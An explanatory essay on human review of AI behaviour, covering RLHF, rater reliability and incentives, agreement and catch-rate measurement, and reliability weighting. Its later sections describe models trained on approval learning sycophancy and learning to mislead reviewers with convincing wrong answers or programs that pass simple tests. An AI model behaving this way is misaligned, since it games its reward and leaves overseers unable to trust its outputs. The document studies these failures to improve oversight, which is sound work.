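# Human Reviewers of AI Behaviour: Their Reliability and Their Incentives

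## Who reviews AI behaviour and how their judgements are used

Human review of AI behaviour means having people judge what an AI system does and acting on their judgements. Developers use these judgements to train systems, decide whether a new version is fit for release and stop mistaken actions before they take effect. Governments and other outsiders use them to check developers' claims. A *reviewer* is anyone whose judgement is used for one of these purposes, including contractors paid by the hour and users who click a thumbs-down.

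Large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, need review because nobody writes their behaviour line by line. A programmer who finds a fault in ordinary software can look for the instruction that caused it, but a language model's behaviour comes from an algorithm that adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts text well. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next word on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A model that has learned only to predict may invent facts or ignore the request, and somebody has to look at its output to find out whether it has.

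Some AI behaviour can be checked automatically, as when a test suite shows whether a program returns the right output. But there is no formula for much of what people want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. An engineer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple definition would often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. The researchers' alternative was to show a person two video clips, each a second or two long, and ask which was better. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 such comparisons, which took less than an hour.

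Their experiments also showed that early judgements become less useful as a system's behaviour changes, so people have to keep reviewing it throughout training. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start, a system playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

### From one rating to a changed model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this method to language models. It starts with a *rater*, a reviewer who scores or compares AI outputs for pay, usually through a contracting firm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset, in which someone asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One answer reads "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, as of the model's last update, and suggests checking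 a recent source. The person prefers the second answer. The training data include the question, the preferred answer and the rejected one, but not the reason for the choice, so they don't show whether accuracy, the caveat or length decided it.

The developer then uses many thousands of these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which scores new outputs in the raters' place. It is often a language model with its final layer swapped for one that produces a single number. Training relies on an assumption about how scores relate to choices, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, then

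probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The training algorithm adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In the example, it raises the score of the Ramaphosa answer relative to the Zuma answer, and also raises the scores of other answers that share its features. If raters liked the caveat, answers to other questions will also score higher when they include caveats. Adding ten points to every answer would leave all the probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the differences between scores. The scores can therefore rank answers but can't show whether any of them is good enough.

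In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates raters' judgements, so the language model may drift towards text that exploits the reward model's errors. To limit this, developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the starting model. The penalty does not correct raters' biases, so if they favour agreeable answers, training can still produce sycophancy, a tendency to please people at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

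A small group of reviewers can have a large effect through this process. To build InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs to compare. The researchers used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, which they then used to train InstructGPT on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. Raters preferred the resulting model's outputs to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. Any errors in the contractors' judgements could also spread through the reward model, and the researchers acknowledged that they had aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves.

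Developers have since varied this method. Direct preference optimisation, for instance, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mixture of reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. How much a rater's choice counts therefore depends on how the developer weights the other signals.

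### The people who do the reviewing

Contract raters make up a large part of this workforce. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. The rater reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques several candidate answers. A single rater decides only which of a few answers is better. According to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), some OpenAI projects involve more than ten thousand contractors, and some contractors only review the work of others. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, confirmed that it also uses human review.

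Domain experts have more say because they often write the standard as well as apply it. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, followed Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She asks a model questions from her own practice and steps in when an answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Experts like her grade with a rubric, a list of criteria they draw up after consulting others in their field. Chiao works through Mercor, which hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, and offers dermatologists up to $250 an hour. In 2023, Google began building its own team of "super raters" with advanced degrees (Goreja, 2025).

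Users also review AI behaviour, mostly without thinking of it as review. OpenAI has used their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal, and it also checks these clicks when it tests a candidate model on a small share of its users. Users know what they meant by a question, while a contractor has to guess. But users may be the worst judges of whether the answer is true, because they asked the question without knowing the answer.

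A developer's own staff also review a model before its release. At OpenAI, internal experts talk to each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks", looking for faults that automatic tests and user trials might miss. Red teams from inside and outside the company attack the model to expose harmful behaviour. These testers supply evidence and opinions, and the company's management decides whether to launch.

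Other reviewers judge single actions. An AI agent carries out tasks in several steps, such as editing files and running commands, and may stop to ask a person for permission. A programmer may also read AI-written code before it enters a product. Each decision matters more here than in rating, because an approved command runs at once and other reviewers' judgements don't average out a mistake.

Outside evaluators, such as external red teams and public bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), judge the developer as well as the model. They assess whether a system is as safe as its developer believes. The effect of their findings depends on whether the developer, a regulator or the public acts on them.

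### What makes a judgement good

*Reliability* is how consistently reviewers judge the same thing, across people and over time. *Validity* is whether their judgements measure what they are meant to measure. Judgements can be highly reliable and still have no validity. For example, two raters who always pick the longer answer will agree perfectly, but their choices don't measure accuracy.

The InstructGPT project had both problems. Its raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. And as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged, the raters had not written the prompts, so they could misjudge what users wanted. More agreement among the raters would not have corrected those misjudgements.

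Disagreement among raters is not always error. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports that noise in preference data is often above 20%. But careful people differ over which of two poems is better, and there is no correct label for that question. A developer who sees a split vote cannot tell from the vote alone whether somebody was careless or the raters have different tastes.

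### Ability, effort and honesty

A reviewer who approves a bad answer may have been unable to tell that it was bad, may not have checked it, or may have had a reason not to report the problem. The record looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ widely.

Some reviewers lack the expertise a task requires. Google's contract raters used to be instructed to skip prompts that were beyond their expertise, for instance in coding or mathematics. In December 2024, Google told the contracting firm that raters should no longer skip such prompts, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. Higher pay does not help a rater who cannot follow a proof, but giving the task to someone who can does, and a better tool may help too. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* makes a similar point about code. Judges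 often cannot tell from reading code whether it will run, but they could run it or get help from another AI system.

Errors of this kind are dangerous because reviewers tend to share them. People who cannot check the substance of an answer may judge it by its tone or by how confident it sounds. If they all do this, hiring more of them only reinforces the wrong ranking in the reward model.

Lack of effort does a different kind of damage, since random choices weaken the training signal without reversing it. One contractor, who had worked on models for various companies, told Cox that they sometimes gave "zero attention to the results" and chose at random. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model carelessness this way, with the rater either taking care or flipping a coin on each item. Suppose 90% of careful raters would prefer answer A, and a pool of raters takes care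 on 60% of items. Then A wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% of the comparisons, and its lead in the reward model shrinks from about 2.2 points to about 1.0. More ratings can make up for some of the loss. Christiano and colleagues had similarly assumed in 2017 that any given response had a 10% chance of being random.

Employers can reduce carelessness by checking raters' work, rewarding careful work, and giving raters enough time. A common check is the gold item, a task with a known right answer that the employer mixes into ordinary work. Training in the subject would not help a rater who never reads the answers.

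The same contractor was also dishonest at times, picking the worst output on purpose to sabotage the training. If the careless 40% of ratings in the pool above instead went to the answer the rater thought worse, A would win only 58% of comparisons and its lead would fall to about 0.3 points. If more than half of all ratings were sabotaged, the order would reverse. The contractor doubted that their sabotage made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. That is probably right for one person in a large pool, but wrong if many raters do the same.

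A reviewer who stays silent about a problem is harder to detect than one who deliberately gives wrong answers, because there is no wrong answer to find. A task lead on a team of Google's super-raters told Fortune (2025) that workers who press for better conditions face intimidation or dismissal. The dispute concerned pay and conditions, so it is not evidence that anyone hid a fault in a model. Still, people who expect to lose their jobs for complaining about wages have reason to hesitate before reporting anything else unwelcome. Training and accuracy bonuses do not remove that reason, but protection against retaliation might, as might using reviewers whose livelihoods do not depend on their answers.

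### Principals and agents

Economists usually describe problems of effort and honesty in terms of a *principal*, who wants work done, and an *agent*, who does it. The two have different interests and different information. (An agent in this sense is usually a person or a firm, and need not be an AI agent.) In the model that Liu, Wang and colleagues build, the AI company is the principal and the rater is the agent. The company offers a contract, and the rater then chooses how carefully to work. Careful work takes more effort, and the company cannot observe it directly. It sees only an imperfect signal, such as the rater's results on a sample of checked items.

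This is the problem of *hidden effort*, meaning care that the employer cannot observe and so cannot pay for directly. The trained model's performance does not solve the problem, because it is known late and reflects the work of many raters. Employers therefore monitor what they can observe. According to Mint, Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software. Logged hours do not show whether a rater read the answer, however. On OpenAI projects, contractors who review other contractors look for repetitive wording and suspiciously fast work, which may mean that a rater had a chatbot do the job. Cox found that several people had lost their positions for doing this.

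The principal-agent relation also repeats along a chain. A developer hires a contracting firm, which hires raters and other people to check them, and each party has its own interests. AISI's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* extends the chain by treating the AI system as the agent and a human as its principal. The rater then supervises the model for a company that cannot fully supervise the rater's own work.

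Contract theory helps more with effort than with honesty. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that raters mean no harm and only want to save themselves trouble. AISI notes a similar limit in a well-known 2015 result, which favours pay that rises linearly with measured output when the principal does not know everything the agent could do, but holds only if the agent has no option, such as sabotage, that could severely harm the principal.

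## Measuring whether reviewers agree and whether they are right

Measuring reviewers requires first deciding what they should judge. In an opinion piece for the Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam describes a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are right, while another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would apply too late. Both may have read the answer carefully, but they disagree because nobody told them whether an omission counts as an error.

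A good rating rule settles such cases in advance by giving examples on both sides of the line. Raters can interpret broad terms differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. They recommend asking about narrower qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, and letting raters answer "cannot judge", because a forced guess looks the same in the data as an informed opinion.

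The next step is a pilot. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a thorough one, carried out for a study of how 284 papers on text generation had used human evaluation. The researchers drew up 37 questions to answer about each paper. In each of four rounds, two of them tried out draft questions on five papers, compared their answers and revised the wording. Three new readers then trained for three weeks. They coded ten papers alone, discussed their differences with the project's leaders, and coded five more. One of the leaders later rechecked 105 papers that other people had coded.

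Few of the 284 papers reported anything similar. Only about half included the guidelines reviewers followed, 46% gave a measure of agreement, and around 30% explained how researchers resolved disagreements, most often by majority vote. Readers cannot tell whether the other teams skipped these steps or took them without reporting them.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It makes reviewers look better than they are when most answers are good. Suppose two reviewers each accept 90 out of 100 answers and agree on 86:

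| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| **A rejects** | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Two people who never read the answers and accepted 90% of them at random would do almost as well. They would both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the answers and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It divides the reviewers' improvement on chance by the largest improvement possible:

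kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. This pair scores so low because, as the table shows, B rejects only three in ten of the answers that A rejects. That disagreement matters because rejections are the main reason for having reviewers.

Kappa also depends on the mix of answers. If the two reviewers had each accepted half the answers and still agreed on 86%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.72. So a low kappa on a set with few bad answers doesn't prove that the reviewers are worse than a pair with a higher kappa on a more even set. Publishing the whole table helps. The number of options matters too. The readers whom Mei and colleagues trained matched the leaders' answers on 81% of yes-or-no questions but only 69% of single-choice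 questions with more options. Kappa was almost the same for both, at 0.51 and 0.52, because guesses coincide less often when there are more options.

Even a kappa of 1 does not show that reviewers are right. Suppose 10 of the chatbot's answers get the eligibility rules wrong, another 20 omit the deadline, and the rating rule mentions only eligibility. Two careful reviewers will reject the same 10 answers and pass the other 20, which could make people apply too late. If one of them also rejected the 20 answers for omitting the deadline, kappa would fall, and a manager who looked only at kappa might send that reviewer for retraining.

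### Catch rates from planted errors

An employer can use gold items to find out whether reviewers are right. A *sentinel task* is a gold item on which the employer knows that the AI's suggestion is wrong. The employer can estimate a reviewer's *catch rate*, the share of real errors that the reviewer detects, from the share of sentinel tasks on which the reviewer spots the error. Sentinel tasks are useful for measurement whether or not the employer also bases pay on them.

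A reviewer who catches 45 of 60 planted errors has an estimated catch rate of 75%, but the test is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 84%. (If the employer repeated the test many times, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.) The result is too imprecise to rank this reviewer above a colleague who caught 41, or 68%. Quadrupling the number of planted errors roughly halves the width of the interval, so with 240 errors and the same catch rate it would run from about 69% to 80%.

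The interval accounts for chance but not for a poor choice of tasks. Suppose the reviewer caught all 30 blatant errors in the 60 tasks but only 15 of the 30 subtle ones. If nine in ten errors in real work are subtle, the reviewer's catch rate in that work will be about 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 50% = 55%, well below the bottom of the interval. Planted errors should therefore resemble those found in actual use, and the employer should report the catch rate separately for each kind. Test conditions should also match ordinary work. If reviewers normally see the AI's suggestion first, they should see it first in the test, because it can anchor their judgement.

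A reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%, so the test must also include correct answers. Suppose 40 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a reviewer catches 75% of the errors but also rejects 10% of the good answers. The reviewer will reject 30 bad answers and 96 good ones. About three-quarters of the rejections will be false alarms, and whoever handles them may stop taking rejections seriously.

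### Estimating the errors nobody found

Sentinel tasks test only for faults that the employer has thought of. Another method starts from real work, which two reviewers check separately. Suppose A finds 40 errors, B finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. B has found half of A's errors. If B is just as good at finding the errors that A missed, then B's 30 are half of all the errors, which makes about 60:

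estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors, a second finds 30, and 20 errors appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors. If the second reviewer also found half of all the errors, there are about 60 in total. Together, the reviewers found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, so about 10 remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

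The method can also be applied to the two reviewers in the kappa example. Each rejected 10 answers, and three of these were the same. If all their rejections were justified, the estimate is 10 × 10 / 3, or about 33 bad answers in 100, and they found only 17 of them. Reviewers who agree on 86% of answers may therefore be missing about half the errors. The rejections need to be checked before doing this calculation, because two people's false alarms tend to fall on different answers, which raises each reviewer's count but not the overlap and so inflates the estimate.

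The calculation also assumes that B is equally likely to find an error whether or not A found it. This is rarely true, because some errors are harder to see than others. If the work contains the 60 errors above and another 40 too subtle for either reviewer to notice, A still finds 40 and B finds 30, with 20 in common. The estimate is still 60, but the true total is 100, and 50 errors remain undetected instead of 10.

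The estimate is too low even if the reviewers sometimes catch the subtle errors. Suppose there are 50 easy errors, which each reviewer has an 80% chance of catching, and 50 subtle ones, which each has a 20% chance of catching. Each reviewer will find about 50 errors. They will have about 34 in common, nearly all of them easy, so the formula gives 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74, when the total is 100. The large overlap on easy errors makes the reviewers seem more thorough than they are.

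An employer should usually treat the result as a minimum. Pairing reviewers with different training or tools helps, because they are less likely to miss the same things. If A looks only for factual errors and B only for security flaws, however, they will find few of the same errors and the estimate will be too high.

### Reviewers who disagree with themselves

Both methods need someone who can decide what counts as an error. There may be no answer key for how harmful a request is, but an employer can still check whether each reviewer rates the same request the same way each time.

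Ghafouri and colleagues describe four such checks. A rater can score the same item again later, score a reworded version of it, compare the same two answers in the opposite order, or answer several questions that bear on the same value. The researchers applied the first two checks to two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100.

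The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which a rater gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases were *non-attitudes*, where the rater had no real opinion and answered because the task required a score. They attributed another 14 to *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment. For example, one rater scored a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, and may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second. These labels are the researchers' interpretations. They also did not require the conversation before the reply to be the same, and a different conversation could justify a different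 score.

PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so the researchers compared prompts with similar meanings instead. They treated three pairs as equivalent, and in 16.7% of the comparisons on these pairs, the same rater gave scores more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different words. This is good evidence that wording can affect ratings, but three pairs are too few to show how often it does, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

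They suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. On a job of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds only $250 to a bill of $5,000. Repeats will not reveal a rater who misreads the rule in the same way every time.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

The paper's most striking claim is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms and shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated an *inconsistency ratio*:

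inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected if the same rater's scores were grouped at random.

A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. The researchers then split the raters at the median ratio, repeatedly drew five raters at a time, and labelled a prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50.

The detailed results show smaller effects than the headline figures suggest. Keeping only the more consistent half of the raters changed the majority label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and keeping only the less consistent half changed it for 11 prompts. The 18.6% appears to come from adding the two counts (28 of 150), although nobody would apply both filters at once. The 13 points are the difference between the two halves' average ratings, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall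 average by only about half that, 6.6 points. Dropping half the raters at random would also flip some labels, because PluriHarms deliberately concentrates on borderline prompts.

The ratio can also penalise raters for distinguishing between benign and harmful prompts on the same theme. Li and colleagues wrote their prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful. A rater who gives a question about the warning signs of self-harm a 10 and a request for methods a 90 has a high variance within the theme and may count as inconsistent, while one who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm looks consistent. This could also explain part of the 13-point gap, since people who react to the topic alone will tend to give scores that are both more uniform and higher. The finding that the less consistent raters were more lenient may therefore reflect the measure as much as the raters. Ghafouri and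 colleagues leave open whether filtering by this ratio would improve a reward model.

### Telling dissent from carelessness

Removing raters is often the wrong response to disagreement. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement: poor task design, ambiguous items and differences in raters' perspectives. If the rule left out the deadline, the employer should correct it and recheck earlier batches. If the user's question was ambiguous, the best answer may have been to ask what the user meant. If reviewers disagree about priorities, such as whether a customer-service bot should offer a refund or try troubleshooting first, Tallam argues that the institution should decide, not a majority vote of contractors.

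Filters that remove unusual raters tend to remove careful raters who disagree along with careless ones. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested several such filters on two datasets whose creators had already identified the careless or dishonest raters by other means. In one dataset, 123 people had rated 350 items for safety, and 19 of them were known spammers. One filter ranked raters by their average kappa with everyone else and removed those at the bottom. The filters worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of raters. When they removed more, the average ratings moved away from those of the genuine raters, because the filters were removing people who had read the items and disagreed.

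Most of the spammers gave answers much like other people's. The few who stood out tended to give the same answer over and over, but many filters are designed to catch spammers who answer at random. Someone who always clicks the most popular answer may agree with the majority more often than a thoughtful dissenter.

One alternative is to estimate a separate answer for each group of raters. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 raters, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority with different views on some items. Standard methods recovered the majority's views but missed the minority's more often as the groups diverged. A model given each rater's group recovered most of both groups' views. Its estimates of raters' competence also had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a standard method.

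Real minorities are harder to identify than those in the simulation, where everyone in a group shared the same opinion. In PluriHarms, raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact. They note that most of the variation came from the prompts by design, which limits how much traits could explain. Even so, an employer who sorted raters by age or politics would probably overlook many dissenters.

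A rater's own record is better evidence. A rater who gives the same unpopular answer when an item is repeated and gets the clear-cut gold items right probably holds a real minority view. The employer should keep those ratings even if it decides not to follow them. Someone who fails both checks is a much better candidate for removal.

### Giving raters different weights

A developer can also keep all the raters but give more weight to some in training. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, first estimate the true preference in each comparison from the votes. They then calculate how often each rater matches those estimates, and revise the estimates by giving more weight to raters who matched more often. They repeat these two steps until the estimates stabilise.

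The method also gives less weight to comparisons that reliable raters disagree on. With five equally reliable raters, a comparison gets a weight of about 0.88 if the vote is unanimous and about 0.51 if it is three to two, whereas ordinary training on majority labels would weight both equally.

The gains were mostly modest. On a benchmark of difficult user requests, the weights raised one model's win rate against an older version of GPT-4 from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered another's from 78.2% to 77.1%. They helped most with a training method that had been unstable on the same data. The researchers tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters. Most raters with extremely low scores had rated very few items, so a low score may reflect a lack of data.

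Other proposals adjust different parts of the model. *PEBS* (2026) deals with raters who use a 0–100 scale differently. If one person's scores run from 40 to 60 and another's from 0 to 100, pooling them produces a reward model that fits an average rater who doesn't exist, so the method calibrates each rater separately. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attaches a weight *w* to each comparison instead of each rater:

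probability of the recorded choice = *w* × *p* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the recorded choice matches the true preference. A weight of 1 means that the label is reliable, 0 means that it is reversed, and 0.5 means that it carries no information. The model can tell reliable labels from reversed ones only if most of them are reliable.

That condition matters for both kinds of reliability weight because they measure how well a label fits the other labels, so they cannot detect an error that most raters share. If most raters prefer confident answers and one checks the facts, the method of Huang and colleagues will tend to give the fact-checker a low score. Using gold items to set the weights would avoid this for questions with known answers.

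### Shifts that a whole workforce shares

Most of these methods treat a rater's reliability as fixed, but people judge differently when tired or distressed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained strain could change what raters prefer. They suspect it would draw raters towards responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. Since raters often work for the same contractor, with similar schedules and material, many might shift in the same direction.

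Collecting and averaging more ratings would not remove such a shift. Suppose raters make 20% of their comparisons under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the more validating answer by 15 percentage points. The overall probability rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points, for example from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits these choices will score the validating answer about 0.12 higher than the other. Training the language model on that reward can magnify the difference. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a strength of 0.1, the odds of the validating answer relative to the other rise by a factor of exp(0.12 / 0.1), or about 3.3, once training reaches its optimum.

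Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation between ratings within a group is 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. Checks based on agreement would miss this problem, because raters whose judgements shift in the same direction still agree with each other.

This algebra shows that a shared shift would survive averaging if it existed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from raters, and the numbers above are illustrations. Their evidence that the work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, where people view violent and abusive material all day, and it may not apply to people who compare chatbot answers. They make five predictions, including that a preference for validating responses will grow with a rater's exposure to distressing content. Their planned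 pilot, on three versions of a public model, will test only whether their measures of emotional style work. Testing the hypothesis itself would require either an experiment that varies raters' working conditions or logs that link each rating to the rater's recent work, and developers and contractors do not publish such logs.

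## Reviewing a system that was trained on reviewers' approval

The share of errors that reviewers catch depends on the errors as well as the reviewers' skill, so it can fall even when their skill hasn't changed. RLHF can cause this because it penalises mistakes that raters notice, which makes those mistakes rarer. It doesn't penalise mistakes that raters overlook, and it rewards mistakes they find appealing more than the right answer.

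A system trained on reviewers' approval can learn to exploit the tastes they share, but not their random carelessness. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite research in which people approved flawed answers that sounded assertive, agreed with the user or ran long. They also mention a model that came to write longer, lower-quality answers after being trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Professional raters can be swayed too. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that people who rate answers outside their expertise use fluency, confidence and length as stand-ins for quality.

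Raters' preference for answers that agree with the user has at least two possible causes. A rater may choose the answer that seems kinder to the user, or may share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that if the second cause matters, people who rate answers to their own questions will produce more sycophantic models than independent raters will. Nobody has tested this yet, but it is a reason to be cautious about users' thumbs-up clicks.

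### How training selects the errors that raters miss

Suppose a model gives a cautious, correct answer 80% of the time and a confident, wrong one 20%. On four-fifths of the questions, raters know the subject and prefer the wrong answer in 20% of comparisons. On the other fifth, they cannot check the facts and prefer the wrong answer in 60%.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the wrong answer's score trails by ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 points on questions that raters can check, and leads by ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 points on questions they can't check. Training then multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by exp(lead / penalty strength), where the penalty is for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the odds on the uncheckable questions rise by a factor of about 58, from 1:4 to about 14:1. The table also shows lighter training, with a penalty strength of 0.5.

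| | Before training | Light training | Heavy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers where raters can check** | 20% | 2% | almost 0% |
| **Wrong answers where they cannot** | 20% | 36% | 94% |
| **Wrong answers overall** | 20% | 8% | 19% |
| **Raters' catch rate** | 72% | 46% | 40% |

The catch rate here is the share of wrong answers that raters would reject in favour of the correct one. Light training more than halves the errors. Heavy training brings them back, although the average reward keeps rising. By then, nearly all the remaining errors are of a kind that raters prefer to the correct answer. If raters had preferred the wrong answer in 40% of the harder comparisons instead of 60%, heavy training would have almost eliminated wrong answers there too.

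An employer who tested these raters with errors from the original model would still measure a catch rate of 72%. Employers therefore need to regularly replace sentinel tasks with new ones that contain errors from the current model, and someone with more time or expertise than the raters has to find those errors.

Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that an unwanted behaviour becomes more common if the answers that show it have a higher average value of exp(score / penalty strength) than the answers that don't. The exponential gives much more weight to the highest scores, so a few answers can decide the outcome. Suppose every correct answer scores 1, while 99 in 100 wrong answers score 0 and the other 1 scores 2. Wrong answers score almost a full point less on average, and training with a penalty strength of 1 cuts their share of all answers from 20% to 9%, but a strength of 0.1 raises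 it to 98%. A developer should therefore inspect the highest-scoring wrong answers, even if the reward model favours correct answers on average.

The researchers also looked for this kind of bias in public reward models. They used factual questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's first reply. For each, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on these prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. The experiment involved no raters, so it doesn't show whether the bias came from raters' preferences or from errors in the reward models themselves.

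A trait can spread even when raters are indifferent to it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a simulation that kept the reward fixed and varied the correlation between good actions and a trait that did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. For example, if well-informed answers happen to be long, training may make answers longer even though no rater cares about length.

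### An experiment with human reviewers, and a challenge to it

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. In one task, a model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks had known right answers, so the researchers could check the reviewers' judgments.

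The researchers trained small models (about 7 billion parameters) on stand-ins for human approval. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because reviewers in a pilot had usually written only two or three simple tests of their own.

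The reviewers were 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students with programming experience. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, could run the programs, and earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know which version of the model had produced an answer. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers, on questions that both versions got wrong:

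| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading, similar judgements** | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| **Reading, general preferences** | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| **Programming, two simple tests** | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely improved. Lack of effort does not explain the change, since reviewers used the full three minutes on the reading questions for both versions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version. Their usual checks had become less informative because wrong programs that would once have failed the first test a reviewer ran now sometimes passed every test. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

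In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the reading questions were unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passages. The model therefore had little chance to learn the right answers, and the reward could depend only on how convincing an argument sounded.

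Chandna and colleagues reran the training using general preferences as the reward. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, unlike in their rerun of the original set-up. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to improve, but the model or prompt must also have contributed to the original fall in accuracy.

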